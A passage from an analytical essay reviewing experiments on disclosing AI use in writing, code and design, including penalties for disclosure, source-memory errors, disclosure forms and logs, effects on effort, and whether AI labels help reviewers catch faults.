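Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Microsoft, where they expected to find hardly any non-adopters. In October and November 2025, 447 engineers each reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Each piece came with a fictional author, either a junior or a very senior engineer, and a short message describing the change. The message ended with a statement that AI had or had not helped generate the code. Reviewers commented on the code, then rated it and its author.

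The AI sentence made no detectable difference. Ratings of the author's competence were 0.034 of a standard deviation lower with it (95% confidence interval −0.130 to +0.061). The penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on the same scale, well outside that interval. Reviewers did respond to the author's job title, rating senior authors as more competent and their code as better, although the code was the same.

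Reviewers may have missed the sentence disclosing AI use. Butler and colleagues did not ask them about it afterwards, but did look at the optional written feedback, where 28 of 238 comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest. Some reviewers had clearly seen the disclosure, but this doesn't show how many. The effect of job titles is weak evidence that reviewers read the message, because the title also appeared beside the author's name and photo at the top of the page, whereas the AI disclosure appeared only in the message.

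Suppose that only reviewers who noticed the sentence could penalise anyone for it, so that the measured effect equals the true effect multiplied by the share who noticed. The most negative value in the confidence interval, −0.130, is 46% of the Chinese company's −0.28. The Microsoft data are therefore consistent with a penalty as large as the Chinese company's only if fewer than about half of the reviewers noticed the sentence. That is possible, but the sentence took up a good part of a short message, and most readers in the news experiment by Cheong and colleagues could recall whether they had seen an AI statement. A penalty half that size would be much easier to miss.

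The explanation that Butler and colleagues prefer is more likely. Almost all of their participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code themselves, and it would be odd for them to look down on someone for doing the same. This fits the split among the Chinese reviewers. But those reviewers had chosen whether to adopt AI, so the split can't show that adopting it caused them to stop penalising others. People who already thought well of AI users may have been quicker to adopt AI.

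Familiarity does not remove the penalty everywhere. Schilke and Reimann found that it shrank but did not vanish among people with favourable attitudes to technology. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 people judged advertisements for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them. The effect was stronger among younger participants, which gives reason to doubt that the penalty will fade as a new generation grows up with the tools.

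These results are compatible if evaluators' reactions depend on whether they do the same job with the same tools as the person they are judging. The Microsoft engineers were judging colleagues who worked as they did. Patients, students and clients were judging someone whose personal attention they were paying for, and they may not have wanted that person to use AI even if they used it every day themselves. This is a guess, and no one has tested it directly. If it is right, an AI label would lower evaluations only slightly within a team of AI users, but much more on work for outsiders.

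### Does the penalty explain the silence?

The penalty experiments show how audiences react, but not that fear of this reaction keeps authors silent. He and Bu suggest stigma as one reason for the low disclosure rate, and Times Higher Education put that explanation in its headline, *Fear of stigma blamed*. But He and Bu also suggest that authors may not know the policies or understand which uses they cover, and their data cannot separate these explanations.

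Surveys of workers provide some evidence that stigma discourages people from disclosing AI use. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe one task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. Willingness to disclose depended less on pride in the work than on what people's communities thought of AI. Some respondents feared that a simple label would make others assume they had done nothing, and said they would disclose if they could explain how limited the AI's part had been. The survey had only 52 complete responses, mostly from heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks and mailing lists, so it is more useful for identifying reasons than for estimating how common they are.

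At Microsoft, where Butler and colleagues found no penalty, engineers also had little fear of one. Their average comfort with managers and colleagues knowing that they generated code with AI was 6.17 out of 7. This is consistent with the stigma explanation, but the evidence comes from one company, and people who say they are comfortable with others knowing about their AI use may still not disclose it.

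Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, studied what Microsoft staff expect of colleagues who send them work made with AI. Drawing on earlier research, they point out that recipients need to know how the sender used AI, but the sender loses standing by explaining it. They also cite evidence that freelancers and other workers tend to assume clients can spot AI use, so they wait to be asked.

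Many people don't report their AI use even though they aren't afraid to. Ahmetoglu and colleagues held design sessions with 11 academics, most of whom had never written an AI disclosure. A professor who used AI to improve her English said that "it would never cross my mind to declare that". Later in the discussion, she remembered also using it to come up with titles. A question about titles might have prompted her to disclose that use, which reassurance about stigma would not have done.

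For people who *are* worried, hiding AI use is often sensible. University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that people lose even more trust when others expose them than when they disclose their AI use themselves, but those who hide it may never be exposed. If disclosure lowers trust in an author by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20 (both numbers are invented), an author who cares only about trust does better by hiding whenever the chance of exposure is below 50%. In the kernel, where maintainers could not prove that a contributor had used AI, the chance was surely far below that. A rule-writer can try to raise the chance of exposure or reduce the trust lost through disclosure, and the second is usually more practical.

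### Source memory

Some authors want to disclose their AI use but get it wrong because they no longer remember who did what. Psychologists distinguish *item memory*, the memory of having come across something, from *source memory*, the memory of where it came from. Someone who remembers a joke but not who told it has item memory without source memory. According to the leading account, the source monitoring framework, people mostly work out a memory's origin from clues such as how it looked, where they were, and whether they remember the effort of thinking of it. When two sources leave similar clues, people rely on how familiar or fluent the thing feels. An AI that writes fluent text on the user's topic, in a window next to the user's draft, leaves clues very similar to those left by the user's own writing.

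In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which of their work came from AI. They gave 184 adults in the United States and Britain eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the ocean. For each problem, participants produced five ideas of one to three keywords, using a chatbot for half the problems and working alone on the rest. They then wrote a sentence expanding on each of their 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half of them. This produced four workflows, with the idea and the sentence each produced either alone or with the chatbot.

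About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence, they said whether they remembered working on it. If they did, they also said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, whether they had written the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would involve remembering their earlier work.

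The percentages below are estimates from the researchers' statistical model of how often participants named the right source.

| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When participants took an idea from the chatbot but wrote the sentence themselves (second row), they correctly identified the idea's origin only 37.7% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. In the other 62% of cases they claimed the idea as their own. Zindulka and colleagues describe this as a 95% fall in the odds of a correct answer, from about 12 to 1 down to 0.6 to 1. Participants apparently mistook their memory of the effort of writing for a memory of having had the idea. People who used AI for both steps did much better, presumably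 because their memories of the idea and of the writing both pointed to the AI.

Participants had little sense of when they were wrong. Their accuracy about ideas fell by almost 55 percentage points between the first row and the second, but their average confidence fell only from 85 to 80 on a 100-point scale. In the second workflow they were, if anything, slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. When asked at the end, they overestimated their accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

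A second model, which separates real memory from guessing, suggests that participants truly remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When they had to guess, they tended to credit themselves with ideas and the AI with sentences. Faulty memory can therefore lead honest authors to report too little AI help with ideas and too much with writing.

The experiment tested memory after AI use with no attribution rule in force. People who know from the start that they will have to report their use might pay more attention to it. The task also differed from ordinary writing in ways that could make sources easier or harder to remember. Participants in the AI conditions could only paste the chatbot's text and delete parts of it, so the sources were easier to tell apart than when people rework a suggestion heavily. On the other hand, 40 short ideas in a single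 sitting are easy to confuse, and an author who spends months on one paper may remember its central idea well. But that author also has to remember over months, rather than the week in the experiment.

Memory failures of this kind can't explain the low rates at the medical journals. An author may forget which sentences came from ChatGPT but will seldom forget using it on the paper, which is all they need to remember to answer a yes-or-no question. Source memory matters when a rule asks for a detailed record of assistance. Questions about ideas also call for care, because in all three workflows that involved AI, participants were worse at remembering where an idea came from than where the wording came from. Yet the computer scientists in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey thought that AI help with hypotheses and research design was among the most important things to disclose.

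### Self-report, guided forms and logs

Most rules let authors describe their AI use in their own words, and the resulting disclosures contain little detail. Researchers consistently expect authors to declare that they take responsibility for AI-assisted work, but Mohapatra and Pruthi found that 98% of the EMNLP statements and 77% of the ICLR ones did not include this declaration. This is partly because none of the four major computer-science societies whose rules they examined specifies what details a disclosure should contain.

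Ahmetoglu and colleagues built a guided form called DAISY to see whether better questions would help. It asks authors how much AI helped with each of six kinds of activity, including brainstorming, coding, analysis and drafting. It also asks which tools they used, what data they gave those tools and how humans reviewed the output. The form then generates a statement that the author can edit.

In the test, 31 researchers each picked a paper they had helped write. They first wrote a disclosure unaided and then used DAISY. Each statement was scored on whether it covered six points: the AI tool's name, its version, where in the paper the authors used it, for what purpose, to what extent, and whether they accepted responsibility. The unaided statements covered 1.90 points on average, and DAISY's automatic ones covered 4.42. The biggest gains were in location, extent and responsibility, each of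 which appeared in fewer than one in six of the unaided statements and in about three-quarters or more of the automatic ones. Participants were not detectably less comfortable submitting the longer statements. When asked which version they preferred, 15 chose the DAISY statement they had edited, 9 chose the one they had written unaided, and 7 chose the automatic text.

Some of this improvement was inevitable because the form itself inserts a sentence about responsibility. Everyone also used DAISY second, after practising on their own, so some of the gain may come from having already thought about the question. But participants left out most of these elements when writing without the form, even though they had first read a definition listing nearly all of them, so separate questions evidently work better than a definition alone.

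The more serious limitation is that the researchers measured whether disclosures were complete but could not check whether they were true. A participant who had forgotten that an idea came from ChatGPT would have filled in the form wrongly, and it would still have been scored as complete. The form does jog some memories. One participant at first thought that no disclosure was necessary, then realised that translation tools and grammar checkers might count. But the form can do little about a person who intends to mislead. One academic in the design sessions said of disclosure in general that "there is no proof in any sense". Another participant edited the automatic statement to make it "clearer and safer" for authors, which may or may not have made it more accurate.

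Detailed disclosures may also be penalized more than short ones. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), an experiment on news readers, detailed disclosures lowered trust and subscriptions, while one-line disclosures did about as well as none. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that making the person's role visible protects their pay. The results may differ because a long account of everything the AI did gives readers more to dislike, while an account of what the person decided gives them something to credit. Until someone tests this explanation, a cautious rule would require a full record for editors or reviewers and a shorter one for the public.

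Automatic logs don't depend on memory, because software records each use as it happens. Some coding agents already do a simple version of this. Butler and colleagues note that Claude Code and others now add a line naming the AI as co-author by default. Authors then don't have to remember or decide to disclose, although they can delete the line, and some kernel maintainers were deleting such tags themselves. The line also doesn't show how much of the program the agent wrote.

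A detailed log of prompts, suggestions and edits would show much more, but it would still have gaps. The software in the memory experiment recorded what participants did with the built-in chatbot, but if they opened an AI tool elsewhere, it could record only that they had switched to another window. Authors could also hide AI use from an employer's logging system by using their phones, and honest authors leave gaps too when they move between several tools. Logs also cover AI activity better than human activity. Choudhuri and colleagues cite the point that a record of what a system did cannot recover judgement that nobody expressed or witnessed. If one programmer thinks hard about an AI's suggestion for ten minutes before accepting it unchanged, and another accepts the same suggestion after ten minutes away from the desk, their logs will look the same.

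Some academics in the DAISY design sessions liked the idea of a log that would later help them draft a disclosure. Others worried that the log would turn disclosure into monitoring, and one wanted it to remain a "trust space". People who expect their employer to read the log have the same reasons to leave AI use out of it as they have to leave an AI label off their work.

A workable compromise is to let authors keep the log themselves and pass on only a completed form. They could use the log to fill in a guided form soon after finishing each piece of work, while they still remember why they accepted or rejected what the AI gave them. Nobody has compared this with free-text disclosure or with a form alone. A trial comparing them would need a known record of who did what, as in the memory experiment, so that researchers could count false statements as well as omissions.

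## How expecting a label changes effort

People who expect their work to carry an AI label may also change how much of it they do themselves. Ekaterina Jussupow of TU Darmstadt and her colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*. Unlike authors under a real rule, participants could not hide their AI use or forget to mention it, because the researchers controlled the disclosure.

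### Two experiments with an image generator

In the first experiment, design students used an image generator to make two pictures on the theme "What Is Beauty?" The researchers asked them to assume that only viewers of the second picture would learn about the AI. The students documented their process and explained it in interviews.

For the first picture, when students expected viewers not to know about the AI, many tried to hide it. Twelve aimed for realistic detail, compared with one for the second picture, and ten tried to avoid the generator's typical mistakes, compared with none. For the second picture, 16 students wanted something surreal or imaginative, up from 3, and four deliberately showed off flaws such as staircases that lead nowhere sensible. Fewer students started with a definite image for the AI to reproduce (3 instead of 9), and more let its output suggest the idea (11 instead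 of 5). In *All just in your head?*, an early talk on this experiment, Heigl described the change as handing over more "divergent thinking", the search for many possible ideas. The students still kept some control, since about as many edited the AI's output for the second picture (18) as for the first (17).

Participants reported spending 4.7 hours on the first picture and 3.6 on the second. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of disclosure, because everyone made the undisclosed picture first and so had practised with the generator before making the disclosed one.

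The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. The researchers recruited 118 designers online and asked each to make "A Portrait of a Good Life" with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. They told each designer that a panel would judge the image. They also said whether the panel would learn that AI was used and whether its members were experts, meaning people with experience of making images with generative AI. Each of the four combinations had about 30 designers.

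*When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026), a press release from Rhein-Main-Universitäten, reports that among designers who expected a lay panel, those who also expected disclosure wrote 31.9% fewer words in their prompts and rated their own effort 13.9% lower. Among designers who expected an expert panel, the differences were small and not statistically significant, but with groups of 30, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

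Prompt length is better evidence of whether the designer or the AI directed an image than of how hard the designer worked. Designers who worked from a clear mental picture averaged 48 words per prompt. One described a couple on a blanket beside an English cottage, then added children and a golden retriever. Designers who delegated the image to the AI averaged 10 words, with prompts such as "Happy people living their best life". Yet the two groups rated their own effort almost identically, at 5.0 and 5.1 out of 7. Jussupow and colleagues also measured minutes spent and the number of prompts, but they cite only prompt length and self-rated effort as support for a fall in effort, which suggests that the other two measures did not clearly change.

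Lay raters then judged the images. Some read that the designer had used generative AI, and others that the designer had used traditional software. Among those who read about traditional software, images whose makers had expected disclosure scored 0.35 points higher for novelty and 0.39 points lower for appeal, on seven-point scales. These raters read the same description of every image, so the difference must come from the images. Telling raters about the AI lowered appeal more, by 0.83 points. Experts saw no difference between images made with and without expected disclosure, but only five took part.

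### Why designers might hold back

Jussupow and colleagues explain the result through *impression management*, Goffman's term for people's attempts to control how others see them. A designer who learns that the panel will know about the AI expects the panel members to be unable to tell her decisions from the AI's, and to assume that the AI made most of them. She therefore expects little recognition for careful work and leaves more of the work to the AI, so the image reflects the generator's ideas more than hers. She has less reason to put in less effort if the panel members have used such tools, because they know how much a person can steer the tools.

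Her fear is realistic. In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University says that when workers disclose AI use without details, managers seem to assume the AI reduced the workers' agency.

The designers' own expectations partly support the explanation. Those facing a lay panel thought that, if it knew about the AI, it would credit them with about one point less effort, out of seven, and guess that they had spent 44 fewer minutes on the image. But they did not expect significantly lower ratings for novelty, appeal or quality, so they seem to have worried more about recognition than about the image's score. However, they answered these questions after finishing, so the low expectations could be a result of the low effort. A designer who had done less work would naturally expect the panel to see less of it.

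The students' attempts to hide the AI suggest another explanation. If people work harder when trying to pass AI output off as human, disclosure would reduce their effort by making the disguise pointless, even if nobody felt discouraged. An additional group of 27 designers, who were told nothing about disclosure, offers a rough check. The researchers used the prompts to classify who had led the development of each image's concept.

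| Who led | Lay panel, not told of AI | Lay panel, told of AI | Expert panel, not told of AI | Expert panel, told of AI | No information about disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 7 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Both | 8 | 10 | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| AI | 9 | 12 | 16 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 23 | 30 | 24 | 27 |

The top row supports the discouragement explanation, because only one of the 23 designers who expected a lay panel to know about the AI led the work, while uninformed designers led about as often as those who expected a lay panel not to know. The "AI" row supports the disguise explanation, because the AI led for 52% of designers in both the uninformed group and the group expecting disclosure to laypeople. With numbers this small, either pattern could be chance. The abstract's statement that the majority of creators withdraw when they anticipate disclosure could also mislead, because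 by this count a majority of uninformed designers left the lead to the AI as well.

### Social loafing and visible contributions

*Social loafing* is the tendency to put less effort into a group task than into the same task done alone. Someone pulling a rope in a team of ten can ease off without anyone noticing. Psychologists have found that people loaf less when others can identify what each person contributed. An attribution rule makes contributions more visible, so by this reasoning it should make people work harder.

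The two predictions conflict only if an AI label identifies the person's contribution. A bare label doesn't, because it leaves the person's share mixed with the AI's, much as a group's total pull on the rope combines each person's pull. An assistance record is closer to measuring each person's pull separately.

As an invented example of how this could change a designer's decision, suppose that another hour of work would improve her image enough to earn 10 points of recognition, and that she values that hour at 6 points.

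- If viewers don't know about the AI, she gets all 10 points and does the work.
- If they see a bare label and credit half of the improvement to the AI, she gets 5 points and stops.
- If they see a record of what she changed and credit her with 9 points, she does the work.

Her incentive to work longer depends on how much recognition she gets for the *additional* effort. A disclosure penalty that took two points off every labelled image would make her worse off, but the extra hour would still earn her 10 points. Evidence that audiences mark down labelled work therefore doesn't show that labels discourage effort.

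*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) provides the closest field evidence on visible contributions. Almog hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise images. Workers chose an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. They knew that a personnel specialist would review their results and that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay. In one group, the specialist would see only how many final answers were correct. In the others, the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Because the employer collected this figure, the experiment tested monitoring of AI use rather than a rule requiring workers to disclose it.

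Workers whose switching was visible spent about 10% longer (two seconds) on their first choices. This fits the social loafing prediction, although they may only have wanted to avoid switching later. The extra time did not make their first answers more accurate.

No experiment seems to have tested whether people put in more effort when they expect an assistance record than when they expect a bare label. Jussupow and colleagues had no condition with a detailed record. Their expert panel provides an indirect hint, since it might have recognised the designers' work without one. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, found that more explicit AI disclosure made potential backers see the creator as more competent and more willing to pledge money themselves. But news readers trusted articles less when the disclosure was detailed. A record would encourage effort only if its readers gave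 the person credit for what it described, and some audiences may not do so.

Researchers could easily add a third group of designers to the existing design and tell them that the lay panel will see which decisions they made. If this group worked harder than the group expecting only a label, that would support the recognition explanation. If the label instead affects effort by giving designers less reason to disguise the AI's work, showing the panel their decisions should make little difference.

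### Avoiding the tool

The designers in Jussupow's study had to use the image generator. People with a choice can avoid AI altogether instead of leaving more of the work to it.

Thomas Prommer, an engineering executive at Adidas, says that when attribution became mandatory, his engineers stopped reaching for AI "because they didn't want their best contributions footnoted as 'cowritten by Claude'". He says crediting the outcome instead of the tool worked better. His account comes from reporting by *Business Insider*'s Shubham Agarwal, as relayed by The Next Web.

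This anecdote about a real mandatory rule comes from a manager, not from the engineers, and it includes no figures for AI use before and after the rule. The engineers may also have kept using AI and stopped admitting it.

Almog's experiment avoids that problem because it recorded every answer as people worked. Workers switched to the AI's recommendation in 30.5% of cases when the switch was private and 26.2% when the specialist could see it. They did not become better at choosing which recommendations to follow, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. Avoiding the AI's advice lowered accuracy because the advice was useful on this task. With a worse tool, the same reluctance might have improved the results.

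The workers held back from using the AI's advice even though they knew the specialist had been told to judge only how accurate they would be on the same task with the same AI. In one group, Almog also told workers that the specialist had heard about their good track records, but this did not help. In an earlier online experiment, Almog (2025) found that people used AI advice less because of how they might look to others, even when no money depended on it.

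The freelancers seem to have feared looking unsure of themselves. After the task, they could choose whether their public feedback would emphasise effort, skill or confidence in their own judgement. The share choosing confidence more than doubled when the feedback would also show whether their AI use was above or below average. Their fear was reasonable, judging by how returning workers rated other workers' profiles in the second job. Although the raters earned more if the person they were paired with was accurate, they penalised three additional switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer.

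Avoiding AI would probably be a problem for an employer who wants staff to use a good tool, but it may suit a teacher who wants students to practise without one. Neither could tell from the number of labels whether the people who use AI openly are contributing less themselves.

### Adding to work that carries a label

Labels can also affect the effort of the next person to handle the work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to rate three slogans that encouraged drinking more water. They told some participants that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the rest that AI software had. At the end, they invited everyone to suggest their own slogan.

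About 26% of participants did so. The AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% of that average. The working paper reports that this effect came mainly from the Dutch sample, but the researchers' own summary, Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, describes the effects as similar in both countries.

An earlier experiment by Abel and Johnson, which Nikolova and colleagues discuss, found the opposite. People who had read a short story labelled as AI-written then transcribed about 19% more words in a one-minute task than people who thought a human had written it. The results may differ because transcribing is routine, whereas proposing a slogan means offering a new idea after another person or an AI has already offered three. If so, an AI label on a first draft could discourage colleagues from suggesting alternatives without making them less willing to do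 routine work on it. In advice published by Brookings, the researchers recommend that employers make individual contributions visible, but their experiment didn't test this.

### From pictures to code, medicine and research

Illustrations, advertisements and similar work for the general public most closely match Jussupow's lay-panel condition. Viewers often know little about the tools, and much of the maker's reward may come from recognition. A bare label could plausibly weaken effort in these jobs, but the 31.9% figure doesn't predict by how much, because the designers each made one image for strangers, with no client or future commissions at stake.

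Programmers have reasons to work hard even when nobody recognises their effort, because their code has to run and they may have to repair it later. Reviewers who write code with AI themselves are also more like the study's expert panel than its lay panel. The results therefore give little reason to expect that a label alone would make programmers less careful on a team with such reviewers, although the null result for the expert panel came from about 60 designers and isn't strong evidence. Avoidance is a more plausible risk, especially where managers use labels to judge performance.

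A doctor who skims an AI-drafted note could harm a patient, so doctors have a reason to check such notes whoever gets the credit. The study's distinction between experts and laypeople is also harder to apply in medicine. A senior doctor reviewing the note may know a great deal about medicine but very little about what a colleague can contribute while working with AI, and so may be closer to the lay panel in recognising that contribution.

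Research falls somewhere in between. Scientists can be embarrassed by a wrong calculation, but they also care about recognition for their ideas, and the design students delegated more idea generation to AI when they expected disclosure. If the same happens in research, a bare label would harm the choice of hypotheses more than the checking of results.

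## Whether an AI label helps reviewers find errors

An AI label can also affect the people who check the finished work. A code reviewer who sees "Assisted-by: LLM" on a patch might spend longer on it, become more suspicious of it, or get better at telling whether it is faulty. These are different effects, though people often treat them as the same. She could spend ten more minutes on a patch and still miss the bug. She could also become so suspicious that she rejects every patch, which would keep out all the bugs even if she couldn't tell which patches were faulty.

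A rule requiring AI labels can help catch errors only if the labels make reviewers better at telling faulty work from sound work, and researchers have rarely measured whether they do. Butler and colleagues used code with planted bugs and found that the AI label made no difference to the number of comments reviewers made, but they did not count how many of the bugs reviewers found.

### Looking longer

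Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations while they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, but the researchers marked some passages as the output of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI. They asked participants to imagine working at a company that allows AI-generated code only if authors label it, so the experiment tested reactions to a label under an imagined rule. Each of seven passages carried the label for some participants and not for others, so differences between the passages could not explain the result.

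Participants fixated for longer on code with an AI label. (A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot, here for more than 200 milliseconds, and usually means the person is processing what is there.) The extra time increased with the complexity of the code. The label made almost no difference on very short, simple passages. It added 5 seconds to a six-line passage with nested conditions, which normally took about 15 seconds, and 15 seconds, or 60%, to a 25-line passage.

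The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between fixations. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues concluded that people spent more time on labelled code without reading it more thoroughly. In interviews, however, many participants said they reviewed it more thoroughly. The researchers' conclusion goes a little beyond what they measured, because a reviewer who thinks hard about one line, or rereads lines, may make jumps of the usual length and still understand the code better.

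Counting the faults that reviewers found would have shown whether the label helped. The researchers planted faults in all four files, but they told participants that they would not assess their performance, and they did not score it. They cite an earlier study in which reviewers who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. That correlation doesn't show that making people look longer would help, since a reviewer who has just spotted a bug will naturally keep looking at it.

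The CodeForgeAI label was also much more prominent than most real ones. It appeared directly above the code, which the editor highlighted, and included the prompt that had supposedly produced it. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt. A one-line tag in a commit message might have a much weaker effect.

The label also did not lead all reviewers to look for the same faults. Twenty participants said they applied the same criteria to all code, while twelve changed theirs, in different ways. For example, a test manager who trusted AI with logic concentrated on code quality, while a developer who expected AI code to pass its tests but still be logically wrong concentrated on the logic. Khojah and colleagues blame company policies that call for care with AI code but don't specify what to check, so each reviewer has to decide.

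### Telling faulty work from sound work

Researchers who want to separate suspicion from skill have to count false alarms as well as faults found. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items, of which 10 are faulty. Without labels, she flags 6 of the faulty items and 9 of the 90 sound ones. With an AI label on every item she is more suspicious, and flags 7 of the faulty items and 18 of the sound ones. (These numbers are invented.)

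| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items flagged | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sound items flagged | 9 of 90 | 18 of 90 |
| Precision (share of flagged items that are faulty) | 6 of 15 (40%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.53 | 1.37 |

With the label, the reviewer caught one more fault, but her precision fell, and so did her *sensitivity*, her ability to tell faulty items from sound ones. A study that reported only the number of faults found would make the label look like a success.

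Psychologists measure sensitivity with a number called *d′* ("d-prime"). Imagine that every item gives the reviewer some impression of how faulty it is, and that she flags whatever exceeds a threshold. The impressions from sound items form one bell curve and those from faulty items form another, further along the scale. *d′* is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. If *H* is the share of faulty items she flags and *F* the share of sound items she flags, then

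*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Without the label, *H* is 0.6 and *F* is 0.1, so *d′* is 0.25 − (−1.28), or 1.53. A reviewer who flags faulty and sound items equally often has a *d′* of zero, however many she flags.

Suspicion on its own lowers the threshold and leaves *d′* unchanged. If the reviewer had only lowered her threshold, she could have caught the seventh fault at a cost of about 14 false alarms. She raised 18, so the label also made her slightly worse at telling the items apart. (In a real study, a difference this small on only ten faulty items could easily be chance.)

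The label might still be worth having. With it, reviewers found one more fault but also raised nine more false alarms. A hospital might accept that if the fault could kill a patient, but a software project that relies on volunteers might not, because somebody has to follow up each false alarm. But an organisation that wants reviewers to be more suspicious can ask them to be stricter with everything, without requiring anyone to disclose AI use.

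### Errors found in code and X-rays

In one small experiment, people fixed more bugs when they knew that AI had written the code. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, gave 28 people, mostly students, three Java programs containing faulty code from Copilot, and told half of them where the code had come from. The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group. They did better on eight of the twelve bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also reported more effort and spent longer in eye fixations, about 254 seconds per task compared with 207.

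The label could have made a difference, because 11 of the 14 uninformed participants had not realised that the code came from an AI. But all the code they checked was faulty. Participants could not raise a false alarm about sound code, so no one can calculate their *d′*, and a group that distrusted everything would also have done well. The informed group also seems to have used Copilot more often during repairs, which may have helped them fix bugs that both groups had noticed. With 14 people in each group, the difference only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.042).

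The errors were also easier to recognise as an AI's than many AI errors would be today. Copilot had given a lion feathers, and had solved a path-finding problem by copying the sample answers into the code. Reviewers who know that a tool makes such mistakes know what to look for, but that knowledge should become less useful as tools improve and their mistakes become less distinctive.

In a medical study, an AI label made specialists more suspicious of advice but no more accurate. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (*Do as AI say*, 2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with written diagnostic advice. The advice was correct for six X-rays and wrong for two. Human experts had prepared all of it, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

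Radiologists thought less of advice they believed came from an AI. But their diagnoses were about as accurate either way, and the supposed source made no detectable difference to how they handled wrong advice. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice. These were commission errors when the doctors thought the advice came from an AI, because the X-ray contained the evidence against it. Each doctor saw only two pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the label.

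A later experiment used the same materials, again with radiologists and other physicians, but gave them only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that, overall, they diagnosed more accurately when the advice carried an AI label. Doctors who follow correct advice more readily will be right more often, so this result doesn't show that the label improved their checking.

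### Labels on true and false claims

Experiments with the public usually measure belief, so they can show whether a label widens or narrows the gap in belief between true and false claims. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight posts from 1 to 5. The posts were about food safety and disease prevention, in the style of the social network Weibo. GPT-4 wrote all eight, four of them accurate and four based on rumours that experts had debunked. The survey software randomly placed a red notice above some posts with the words "detected as being generated by AI".

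The label lowered the credibility scores of true posts by about 0.21 points and raised those of false posts by about 0.71. In the researchers' statistical model, true posts scored 0.84 points higher than false ones when neither had the label. When both had it, false posts scored 0.09 points higher, a difference that could be chance. In effect, participants could not tell true posts from false ones when the posts were labelled.

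Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold and poor at explaining, which makes true claims less believable. They did not test this explanation. Alternatively, participants may have taken the word "detected" to mean that somebody had already examined the post. Disliking AI did not fully protect people, since even participants with strongly negative attitudes toward it believed false claims in the food posts more when they carried the notice.

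Most earlier studies had not found this reversal. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in a representative British sample thought an article less accurate when it carried an AI label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people news posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. Labelling the AI-generated pictures made people less inclined to believe the claims that came with them, whether those claims were false or true.

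The experiments found different effects of labels on false claims, perhaps because they used different media, wording and audiences. But labels made *true* content less credible in both the Chinese posts and the AI-illustrated news. Altay and Gilardi, whose work Höltervennhoff and colleagues discuss, found that people distrust labelled headlines because they assume an AI wrote the whole text. A fuller account of what the AI did might correct that assumption.

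These results may not apply to professional review. Participants judged short posts at a glance, while a programmer can run the code and a journal reviewer can check the references. The experiments are most relevant to rules on informing the public, such as the EU's requirement to disclose some AI-generated text.

### Attention to unlabelled work

A reviewer with no extra time can look longer at labelled work only by spending less time on something else. In the earlier journal example, 18 of 100 submissions carried an AI label, and about half of the other 82 had also used AI.

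Suppose that reviewers have 1,000 minutes in total, or 10 per submission, and spend 60% longer on each labelled submission than on each unlabelled one, the largest increase in the eye-tracking study. Each labelled submission then gets about 14.4 minutes, and each unlabelled one about 9. This shifts 80 minutes to the labelled submissions, about half of it from submissions whose authors used AI without saying so.

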